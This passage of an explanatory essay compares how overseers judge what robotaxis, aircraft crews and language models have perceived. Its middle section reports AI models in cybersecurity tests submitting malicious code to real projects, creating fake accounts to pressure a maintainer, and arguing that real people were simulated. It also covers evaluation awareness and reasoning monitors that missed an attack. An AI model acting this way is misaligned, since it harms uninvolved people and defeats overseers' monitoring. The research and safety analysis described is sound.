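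Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That record is encouraging, but its value depends on whether anyone would have caught a violation. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car. Part of the period also fell during school holidays. Koopman expected the NTSB to take 12 to 24 months to finish its final report.

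### Cruise: what the car registered

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, struck her, stopped, and then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned, and an analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and she was in clear sight throughout. Its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the possibility of one. One of the robotaxi's cameras recorded the Nissan striking her 2.9 seconds before the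 robotaxi hit her.

Tracking then became intermittent. The software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, and it sent a braking command in response to "occupied space" in front of the car. Braking half a second earlier, as she entered the lane, would have avoided hitting her.

The software also misclassified the collision as a side impact, as Cruise later acknowledged, and the car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping. The woman was so close that the car's body blocked much of the view from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Her feet and lower legs were visible in the wide-angle camera on the left side the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

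A wheel then spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software detected a problem with the car's motion and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Someone watching remotely could easily have thought the car stopped because it had finally detected her. Stopping was right, but the software still had no record of a person under the car.

### Cruise: what people concluded

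Cruise's remote assistance contractors worked in Arizona, several hundred miles away. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second video that covered only the collision. They had live video and audio within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. One account in the Quinn Emanuel report describes seeing the woman flung onto the hood and being able to "see and hear the bumps".

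According to Koopman, the contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. The quoted words show that the contractors knew the car had hit someone and was moving. They could have inferred from this that the victim might be underneath, but the quotes don't show that anyone did so in the few seconds before the car stopped.

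Managers in San Francisco took longer to learn of the dragging. According to Koopman, Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Electrek (2024) reports that some employees still did not know about it hours after the crash, when the company issued a press statement. Cruise could have known sooner if the Arizona contractors had clearly reported what they saw.

The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that the company's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October. More than 100 employees knew before meetings that day with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise's staff intended to play a 45-second video in those meetings and let the "video speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging and assumed that officials would see it and ask questions.

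The video had nine panes, and internet problems in three of the meetings probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The curse of knowledge may also have contributed, since Cruise's staff knew what to look for and the officials did not. The Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of failing to disclose the second movement, said it had learned about the movement from another agency, and suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise's employees said they had shown the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments without connection problems and had fully discussed the dragging with them.

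The law firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, which is another reason for some caution about its conclusions on the company's intentions. The firm could not determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles saw. It could tell which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs showing that the car had moved. Access to the evidence did not prove that an employee had understood it, as with the pilots who looked straight at a wrong mode label.

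### Would human confirmation have helped?

In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again, and suggests that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. This is convincing because the woman was under a stationary car, and a few minutes of waiting would have given people time to look.

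The quality of the confirmation would still have mattered. A contractor who saw only the three-second clip would have known about the impact but perhaps not where the woman was, while the left-side camera would have shown her legs. A useful procedure would therefore have required the contractor to locate the person hit before approving any movement. Asking only whether the car could proceed would have encouraged a quick reply like the one the Austin car received.

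Waymo's letter describes a different policy. An alert to confirm a collision should reach its staff in about 100 milliseconds, but the car is designed to pull over after detecting a collision whether or not they confirm it. Pulling over can be justified because a car stopped in fast traffic is a hazard. But the policy relies on the car to establish that nobody is underneath, the judgment that failed at Cruise.

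### Whether remote advice is only advice

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles can drive safely without remote staff and will not follow dangerous suggestions. The table combines their letters with the delays given in the Markey report.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice to trucks | None given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
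| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | None given |
| Waymo | Advise; US specialists can also prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 ms |

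Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla is the clearest exception to the claim that remote staff only advise, because its operators can take direct control if every other option has failed. While they are in control, they need to know what is around the car and cannot leave that to the software.

At the other companies, remote agents advise the vehicle but don't drive it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. Zoox says its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the agent's picture was out of date. Aurora's trucks are meant to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers.

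Markey's office replies that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances. The criticism is strongest when a car asks a remote agent to identify something, as it did in Austin. A car can check a suggested path against the obstacles it detects, but it may ask what something is because its own sensors have not settled the matter, and then it has little means of catching a wrong answer. In Austin, no obstacle blocked the car's path past the bus. An agent who cannot steer or brake the car can therefore still supply the information on which it acts.

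Remote staff can better judge what a car has perceived if they see what it plans to do. Motional's cars send the remote agent a proposed plan along with the surrounding context, and Zoox's staff can see the actions a car plans to take. If the planned path ran straight through a person on the road, staff could tell that the car had not registered them, which they could not tell from the camera picture alone.

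People outside the companies don't know how much driverless cars depend on such help. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request it and what share of sessions changes a car's plan, but all seven declined to give figures. Waymo argues that the number of requests would be misleading because its cars usually resolve the problem themselves after asking for help. That is a fair objection to publishing the number of requests, but not the share of sessions that changed a car's plan. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but without the total number of interactions, this shows only that the mix of problems has changed.

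## Judging what a language model knows from what it writes

The Waymo car in Austin sent its remote agent a one-line question, whereas a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write pages about what it found and how it reached a conclusion. That gives an overseer far more to examine, but the writing is equally fluent whether the model already knew the relevant fact, had just looked it up or produced something that only resembles an answer.

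### What the model had to go on

A model gets most of its general knowledge from training on a very large body of text. It may barely learn a fact that appears there only rarely, so it can describe a famous court case accurately and invent details of an obscure one in the same tone. The text also ends at some date, and the model may fail to allow for the time that has passed since training. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 whether a person it had come across online was real. The model had been in use since June 2026, but it sometimes argued that its surroundings must be artificial because the dates it saw were in 2026.

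During a session, the model can also use its context, which is the text it has been given. This includes the conversation, usually some instructions from the company that runs the service, and any files the user has supplied. The context has a maximum length, so a service may pass on only extracts of a long document. If a user uploads a 200-page contract, asks how to end it and gets a sensible answer, they cannot tell whether the model was given the termination clause or described what such contracts normally say. A better test is to ask for something that only this contract contains, such as an odd reference number, because a model that wasn't given the relevant page is unlikely to guess it.

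In tasks that last for hours, the model's context fills up. The software then has the model summarize its work and replaces the original text with the summary, a step called compaction. From then on, the model relies on these notes, including any mistakes in them. In one test, Mythos 5 called real people "personas" in its notes, so it began its next stretch of work with that error.

Tools such as web search let a model get information it lacks, but the model may answer without using them. When it does search, it gets only what the tool returns, which may be old, incomplete or, in a test, made up by the testers. Some services show which pages the model opened, but not what it took from them.

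### Why answers seem more reliable than they are

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, measured how well people can tell from a model's answer whether it knows the answer. Participants saw multiple-choice and short-answer questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Participants could not see those probabilities.

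To score both, the researchers used expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a user gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 70% of them are right. The user gives another 40 answers a 60% chance, and 55% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated user would score 0.

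The models' confidence had much lower error than the participants' estimates, across different models and both kinds of question. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. So the models had usable information about their own reliability that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

A user can have a low calibration error and still be unable to spot mistakes. Someone who gave every answer a 70% chance of being right would have an error of 0 if 70% were right, but could not tell which ones were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and found that the models' confidence separated them better than people did on this measure too.

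Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's confidence, expressing doubt where it was low. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may express doubt differently, but people probably still take length as a sign of knowledge. This habit is reasonable with a human expert, since most people find it hard to write at length about something they do not know.

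Matching a model's wording to its confidence helps only if that confidence is well calibrated. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A user who relied on a model's confidence would therefore be misled mainly on hard questions, which are also the hardest to check.

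### From a few answers to the rest

Users usually try a model on a few questions and then decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such generalisations across 79 kinds of task. People saw how a model had answered one question and reported whether this changed their view of how it would do on another.

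When mistakes had serious consequences, a model that performed better on average could do worse than a weaker one on the questions that people chose to give it. This can happen because people who see an impressive answer from a model go on to give it kinds of work it does badly, while they are less likely to give such work to a weak model.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expected a model to find the same mathematics questions hard that people find hard. If it failed an easy question, participants took that as strong evidence that it would fail harder ones, and if it solved a hard one, they expected it to solve easier ones. This inference works for people, but in this experiment the model's success was unrelated to how difficult humans found a question. People similarly assume that a robot's senses resemble their own. Assuming that a system is like a human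 is a natural starting point, but it can be badly wrong.

A model's answers to a few questions are evidence of how well it will answer very similar ones. A lawyer who has checked a model's summaries of thirty leases has learned something about how well it will summarize the next one, but much less about whether it can find a relevant court decision.

### Has the model noticed the test?

People who test models also have to judge whether a model has recognised that it is probably being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters because a model might behave well in a test and differently in ordinary use. Testers look for it mainly in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out while they work and that users often see only in summary.

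A model that writes that it may be in a test has clearly considered the idea, but a model may also recognise a test without writing so. Järviniemi and colleagues ran models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises whose hidden purpose was to see whether the models would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test of its conduct in only 2% of samples while working, but it identified this purpose in 45% of its answers when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for.

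Neither figure measures how often the model recognised the test as it worked. The lower one misses any recognition that the model did not write down, and the higher one may include cases in which the model worked out the test's purpose only because it was asked.

A model may notice that a website is simulated without realising why. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. But OpenAI has also found models stating that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. A model's statement that its surroundings are fake is therefore imperfect evidence even that they are fake.

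A model's apparent improvement is hard to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and another later Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. The later models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. They may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement was due to each.

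More realistic tests help somewhat. In an earlier UK AISI study, *Investigating models for misalignment*, models could not reliably distinguish replayed tasks from real use, although scenarios about safety remained somewhat recognisable.

### What Mythos 5 took to be real

Investigators had to ask what a model had understood after a UK AISI test went wrong in July 2026. The institute had given Mythos 5 a common kind of cybersecurity exercise, retrieving protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. After the expected methods failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in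 nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for generally released models were off.

A week after discovering the incident, the institute did not yet know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The model's written reasoning gave mixed evidence. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the line "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", which refers to the website that hosts the project. But the model also wrote that the maintainers were part of the simulation, while describing other users in the same discussion as real, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Whether the model "knew it was real" therefore depends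 on whether "it" means the website, the maintainers or the other users.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October with the full report by Järviniemi and colleagues, reports an attempt to explain the behaviour. The researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and had it summarise its work. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let some copies of the model continue in a simulation with no internet access and asked others directly about the maintainer. Comparing the two showed whether the clarifications changed the model's actions as well as its answers.

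Anthropic ran replays of its own, which Infobae describes. The table puts the two sets side by side.

| Replay by | What the researchers added | When | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Järviniemi and colleagues | 16 clarifications | About to submit the code | Continued the attack in all 25 replays |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | The same, plus a section telling it not to attack | About to submit the code | Continued in 3 of 25 |
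| Anthropic | A warning that its actions could harm real people | Before the attack | Began the attack in 13%, against 83% without the warning |
| Anthropic | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | During the attack | Stopped in 5%, against 2% without the evidence |

After about four clarifications, on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its behaviour didn't change until the notes explicitly told it not to attack, which made a large difference. If it had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, the clarifications should have stopped it. It seems to have been far more sensitive to the instruction than to the reasons for it.

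Timing probably explains much of why the warning in Anthropic's replays (the 13% result) worked better than the clarifications. The warning came before the model had started, whereas the clarifications came when a model already had code ready to submit. Anthropic calls this effect momentum. Once the model had taken several steps, it treated the plan as settled in its own progress notes.

### What the replays left open

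A model's answers under questioning vary too much between related questions to show that it knew something and failed to act on it. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether a real person would come to harm, six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they had said yes. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. A direct question also draws attention to an issue the model may not have been considering while it worked, just as a question about a test may prompt it to think of one.

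The replays were simulations too, so a model that suspected this could have treated the clarifications as part of the fiction. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison for that reason. They think simulation awareness did not undermine their main findings on Mythos 5 but may have affected details.

Researchers describe Mythos 5's behaviour as motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish the task shapes the conclusion. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found were for the maintainer being simulated.

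That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so any argument for simulation had to have a flaw somewhere, while arguments against it could be sound. A list of bad arguments would therefore lean towards simulation even if the model had no motive. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

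Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. They call their evidence for this indirect because they lacked detailed information about the training. The replays can show which changes would have altered the model's behaviour. This narrows the possible explanations but leaves more than one, and the replays cannot recover what the model took to be real during the original run.

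### When stated beliefs mislead

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, separate from the institute's, in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It said the models appeared to have attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model had said.

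In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the rest.

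Some difference was reasonable, because the exercise's instructions had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and because the fresh copies were asked directly about realism. But hundreds of signs of real systems should have outweighed one sentence in the instructions, and the model never systematically tested whether the systems were real.

The model's answers also varied with factors unrelated to the evidence. It acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of ordinary follow-up answers, and in 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Late in the run, it almost never acknowledged possible harm, but the rate rose to about 40% after it had summarised its work and started from the new notes.

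Training could make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of its behaviour. If developers penalised a model for writing about the shortcuts it takes, it might learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them as often.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 20% of its tasks, and such a penalty raises the share of shortcuts it doesn't mention from 10% to 40%. An overseer who counted only the admitted shortcuts would see them fall from 18% of tasks to 12% and think the problem had shrunk by a third. When the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that the model took one would rise from about 2% to 9%.

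### Why written reasoning is still worth reading

Written reasoning is still useful, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it was crucial to understanding the incident at all. It showed that the model was calling real people personas and, in other runs, why a model did not attack. The reasons written for not attacking were mostly scope or harm in Opus 5's runs and mostly practical obstacles in Mythos 5's. Both look like restraint from outside, but a model stopped by obstacles may attack when they are gone.

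The reasoning can also affect what a model does next. Another of Anthropic's three incidents involved an internal research model that had broken into outside systems and then stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stood down within ten steps in 5.5% of replays. It always stood down when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did when they began it with a statement that everything was simulated. The written reasoning therefore partly caused the behaviour, at least for this model at this point.

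By contrast, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when signs of realism were added. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

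Written reasoning is therefore a more reliable guide to what a model is planning than to whether the plan is harmless. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one with the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that watched and blocked actions in real time caught this behaviour reliably.

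### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. In principle, these could reveal something the model has registered but not written. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes how Anthropic already uses activations to look for unspoken evaluation awareness.

For the malicious package, Anthropic used two such tools. One measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated without hedging, words of doubt such as "probably" registered at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text. The other tool translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated,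 the translation indicated that it was real.

These results are consistent with the model having registered more doubt than it wrote, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive. The translating tool can invent things, so the significance of the 19% depends on how often the tool would report that a website is real without evidence from the activations. An activation may also encode that a website is real without that information affecting the model's next action. The replays found the same gap between the model's answers and its behaviour.

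The tool's output also showed signs that the model was rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which it had described its actions as harmless. One translation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the model was then writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may only have been describing that text.

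## Reports and displays that make a system's perception easier to judge

Tools for looking inside a language model have so far given inconclusive results, and a controller has no such tool for a helicopter crew. A simpler way to check whether a crew or machine has perceived something is to ask for a report that it could not easily give without having perceived it.

### Asking for something the controller can check

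A crew looking at the wrong lights can easily report "traffic in sight," but they would find it much harder to give the right airplane's position and direction correctly. The controller can check their answer against the radar.

Suppose again that a crew has a 0.6 probability of seeing the right airplane, and that 98% of crews who see it and 50% of those who do not say "in sight". The bare phrase then raises the probability to only 0.75. Now suppose the controller also asks for the airplane's direction and movement. Crews who see it get both right 92% of the time, while crews who only claim to see it get both right 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio of "in sight" with correct details is then

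(0.98 × 0.92) / (0.50 × 0.10) = 0.902 / 0.05 ≈ 18,

which raises the probability to about 0.96. "In sight" with wrong details would lower it to about 0.21, so the controller would know that the crew needed help.

Details are useful only if they differ between the right airplane and those likely to be mistaken for it. When the Washington controller first told the helicopter crew about flight 5342, the approaching airplanes looked like a tight cluster of lights near the horizon, according to the NTSB. "Twelve o'clock", meaning straight ahead, would have described any of them. By the controller's second question, 20 seconds before the collision, the airliner was to the left, while the instructor apparently thought it was one of the airplanes ahead. Stating the airplane's direction at that point would have exposed the mistake, though there would have been little time left to act.

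The NTSB notes that if the second question had included a direction such as "ten o'clock", the instructor would have known where to look. But a crew can repeat a direction without having seen anything, so a controller could give the direction and ask for a different detail, such as which way the airplane is turning. Longer exchanges take up radio time, which was scarce at Washington, so they make the most sense when several aircraft lie in the same direction or two paths will cross.

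Better phrases also help only if crews use them. The Army's training manual already had terms for traffic that a crew member had identified ("visual") and had not identified ("no joy"). Under the manual, crew members were supposed to point out threatening traffic to each other by clock position, altitude and distance. The instructor had reportedly taught crew coordination five days before the accident, but he never told the pilot beside him where the airliner was. His quick reply on the radio probably reassured her that he had found it.

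### Alerts that do not depend on the crew's eyes

Electronic traffic systems can provide a more independent check than asking the same crew again. The airliner carried a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which locates other aircraft by querying their transponders. With a newer technology, ADS-B, aircraft broadcast their positions, and others with a receiver can display them. The NTSB simulated the alerts the two crews could have received.

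| System | Crew | Seconds before the collision | Spoken alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS, as fitted | Airliner | 19 | "Traffic, traffic" |
| Next-generation collision avoidance (ACAS Xa) | Airliner | About 27 | Traffic alert |
| ADS-B display, first alert | Airliner | 59 | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" |
| ADS-B display, second alert | Airliner | 35 | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" |
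| ADS-B app on a tablet | Helicopter | 48 | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, 2 miles, 500 ft above" |

If a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to recognise a threat and avoid it, the actual alert left the airliner's crew about 6.5 seconds to find the helicopter. The ADS-B alerts would have left them about 46 and 22 seconds, and would have indicated where to look. When investigators gave a different crew the "Traffic, traffic" alert in a simulator, the captain looked ahead and saw only the river.

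The tablet's warning time of 48 seconds before the collision is misleading, because the helicopter crew would probably not have noticed the warning. They had tablets that could run the app, but their helmets could not receive its audio. Other pilots in the battalion said that low-level flying on these routes was too demanding for them to watch the screen. The app also gave no spoken alerts below 250 feet, and the helicopter was only nine feet above that.

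A traffic display is also a partial report, because an aircraft that does not broadcast may not appear on it. Eight of the battalion's 25 helicopters, including the one in the accident, had no recent record of broadcasting. On seven of them, the broadcast setting read "ON", but a wrongly programmed time source prevented any broadcast. A pilot who checked the setting would have wrongly concluded that the helicopter was broadcasting its position to other aircraft. When the NTSB simulated the airliner's display, it also used data from a service that relays radar positions. Without a source like this, the display would not have shown the helicopter.

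Some systems go further and tell pilots to climb or descend, so nobody has to infer whether the pilots have seen each other. TCAS does not give these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, because they would often interrupt normal landings. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the effect of a lower limit, running at least 100 variations of each case. Allowing TCAS to give instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 65%, and doing the same with ACAS Xa cut it by more than 90%. A version still in development for helicopters cut the risk by more than half without any change to the airliner's limits.

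These figures assume that pilots always follow an instruction within five seconds. They also don't account for extra false alarms, which could teach crews to hesitate. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits would be safe before requiring them. It also recommended that traffic alerts state the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, and that aircraft carry an ADS-B receiver wherever they must broadcast. The FAA had said in November 2024 that existing requirements were adequate, but an official later told the investigation's hearing that the agency supported the receiver rule.

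Another possible check is to put helicopters and airplanes on one radio frequency so that crews can hear each other. In the simulator, two airline crews flew the approach to runway 33 while listening to recordings that included the helicopters' transmissions. One first officer said the radio drew his attention to an airplane taking off rather than to the helicopters, and both pilots in the other crew also focused on other things. Two crews are too few to settle the matter, but extra information does not guarantee that a busy pilot will notice the important part.

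### A model of what a display should show

Designers of displays for robots and uncrewed vehicles often start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapted it from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person understands. The SAT levels describe what a display shows that person about the machine. The last column applies the model to a driverless car that meets a police officer at a junction.

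| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goals and proposed actions | The car is stopping |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it considered | It has taken the officer's raised hand as an order to stop |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the forecast is | It expects to wait, but may have misread the gesture |

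A person needs Endsley's lower levels to reach the higher ones, but a display can skip a SAT level. If time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Level 2 is often essential for judging perception, though, because a car that stops for the officer gives the same Level 1 message as one that stops for a parked van.

The model has no separate level for what the sensors have detected. A designer can include detections under the machine's state or its reasoning, but could also follow the model closely and leave most of them out. The scheme Drury and colleagues devised for drones has a similar gap.

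Chen and colleagues judge a display by whether operators accept the machine's correct decisions and override its wrong ones. They do not expect transparency to make people trust a machine more, and trust should fall if a display reveals that the machine is unreliable. An experiment that finds only higher trust has therefore not shown that the display works. They also expect more information to increase the operator's workload, and suggest reducing that workload by using well-integrated graphics and having the computer calculate the chance of success.

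### What experiments on transparency have found

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched 1,575 papers and found 17 suitable experiments. Nine measured situation awareness, and the results were either better or unchanged. Only two studies found a higher workload. The reviewers thought transparency promising when people evaluated a machine's proposals or supervised it and could intervene. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only watched.

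Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without relevant expertise, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. In one study, the benefit of a transparent display depended on the measure. Participants scored higher with the display on a test of what they knew, but they did not rate their own awareness higher.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of the experiments, which used licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded faster and reported less workload when displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. In the third experiment, a single automated agent ran the whole plant, and separate screens showed operators its activities. These screens had no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer deviations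 in the plant and verified less information. They may have watched the agent instead of the plant, or taken its detailed account as a sign that all was well.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* is less favourable than the review. It combined ten studies and did not find conclusive evidence that transparency improves task performance on average. In a talk summary published by TorCHI, Rajabiyazdi adds that even similar settings have given contradictory results. By contrast, Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that performance consistently improved across their own studies of the SAT model. These positions can all be correct, because a display may work well on the tasks its designers know best while the average effect across many designs remains uncertain.

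*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one of the clearer positive results. In the experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles each time based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. An automated adviser recommended one and was right 75% of the time. The display always showed how the adviser weighed these factors. In half the missions, it also showed which conditions, such as rain, the adviser had factored in and how it predicted they would affect each plan.

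The fuller display helped students tell good advice from bad. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the adviser more. But in earlier studies of the same kind of task, the benefit came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice, and in one study transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. An overseer's main job is often to catch the machine's mistakes, so a higher average score could hide a failure to catch them.

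In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had twenty-four Army aviators handle several tasks at once while a computer estimated their workload and took over a task when that workload was too high. Displaying the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and hurt their multitasking, and they understood and predicted the situation better with a plainer display. Showing this information alone did not significantly change their trust. They relied on the automation more appropriately when they could choose whether to hand over a task.

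The two experiments probably had different results largely because the extra information was more useful to the students than to the aviators. The students had one decision to make, and the display gave them what they needed to check it. The aviators' display explained why the computer was offering help, while they had several other tasks to watch. Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with more detail on request or in selected phases of flight. This is sensible for a busy cockpit, but an overseer who does not know that a machine has missed something has no reason to request more detail.

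Other results suggest that the benefit depends on the task. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), additional information improved performance only when a recommendation accompanied it. Rajabiyazdi tested 24 people with a system that advised on equipment maintenance, and found no evidence that showing its reasons improved how they used it. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an automated collision-avoidance system. Transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload, according to the dissertation that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. This is better evidence about professional overseers than most of the experiments on students.

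### Screens that draw what a car has detected

Some automated cars draw the vehicles and people around them on a dashboard screen. This could solve part of the problem with silence, because a driver who sees a van on the road but not on the screen has some evidence that the car missed it.

Suppose a driver is 90% sure that the car has detected a van ahead. If the screen draws 95% of the vans the car has detected and 1% of those it has not, the driver's confidence should fall to about 31% if the van is missing from the screen and rise to about 99.9% if it appears. But if the car brakes for only 70% of the stationary vans it detects, the driver should still be no more than about 70% sure that it will brake.

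Degani's test is whether a display distinguishes between states that matter. A screen fails it if it uses the same symbol for a van the car will brake for and a van the car will ignore. In Tempe, the software detected the woman but kept misclassifying her, so a simple box marking her on a screen might have reassured an operator at the wrong moment. The screen would be more useful if it also showed the car's planned path and marked the objects the car was slowing for.

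A driver who has seen the screen show hundreds of moving cars correctly may also assume that it will show stationary cars, which it may leave out. And drivers have to look away from the road to compare it with the screen.

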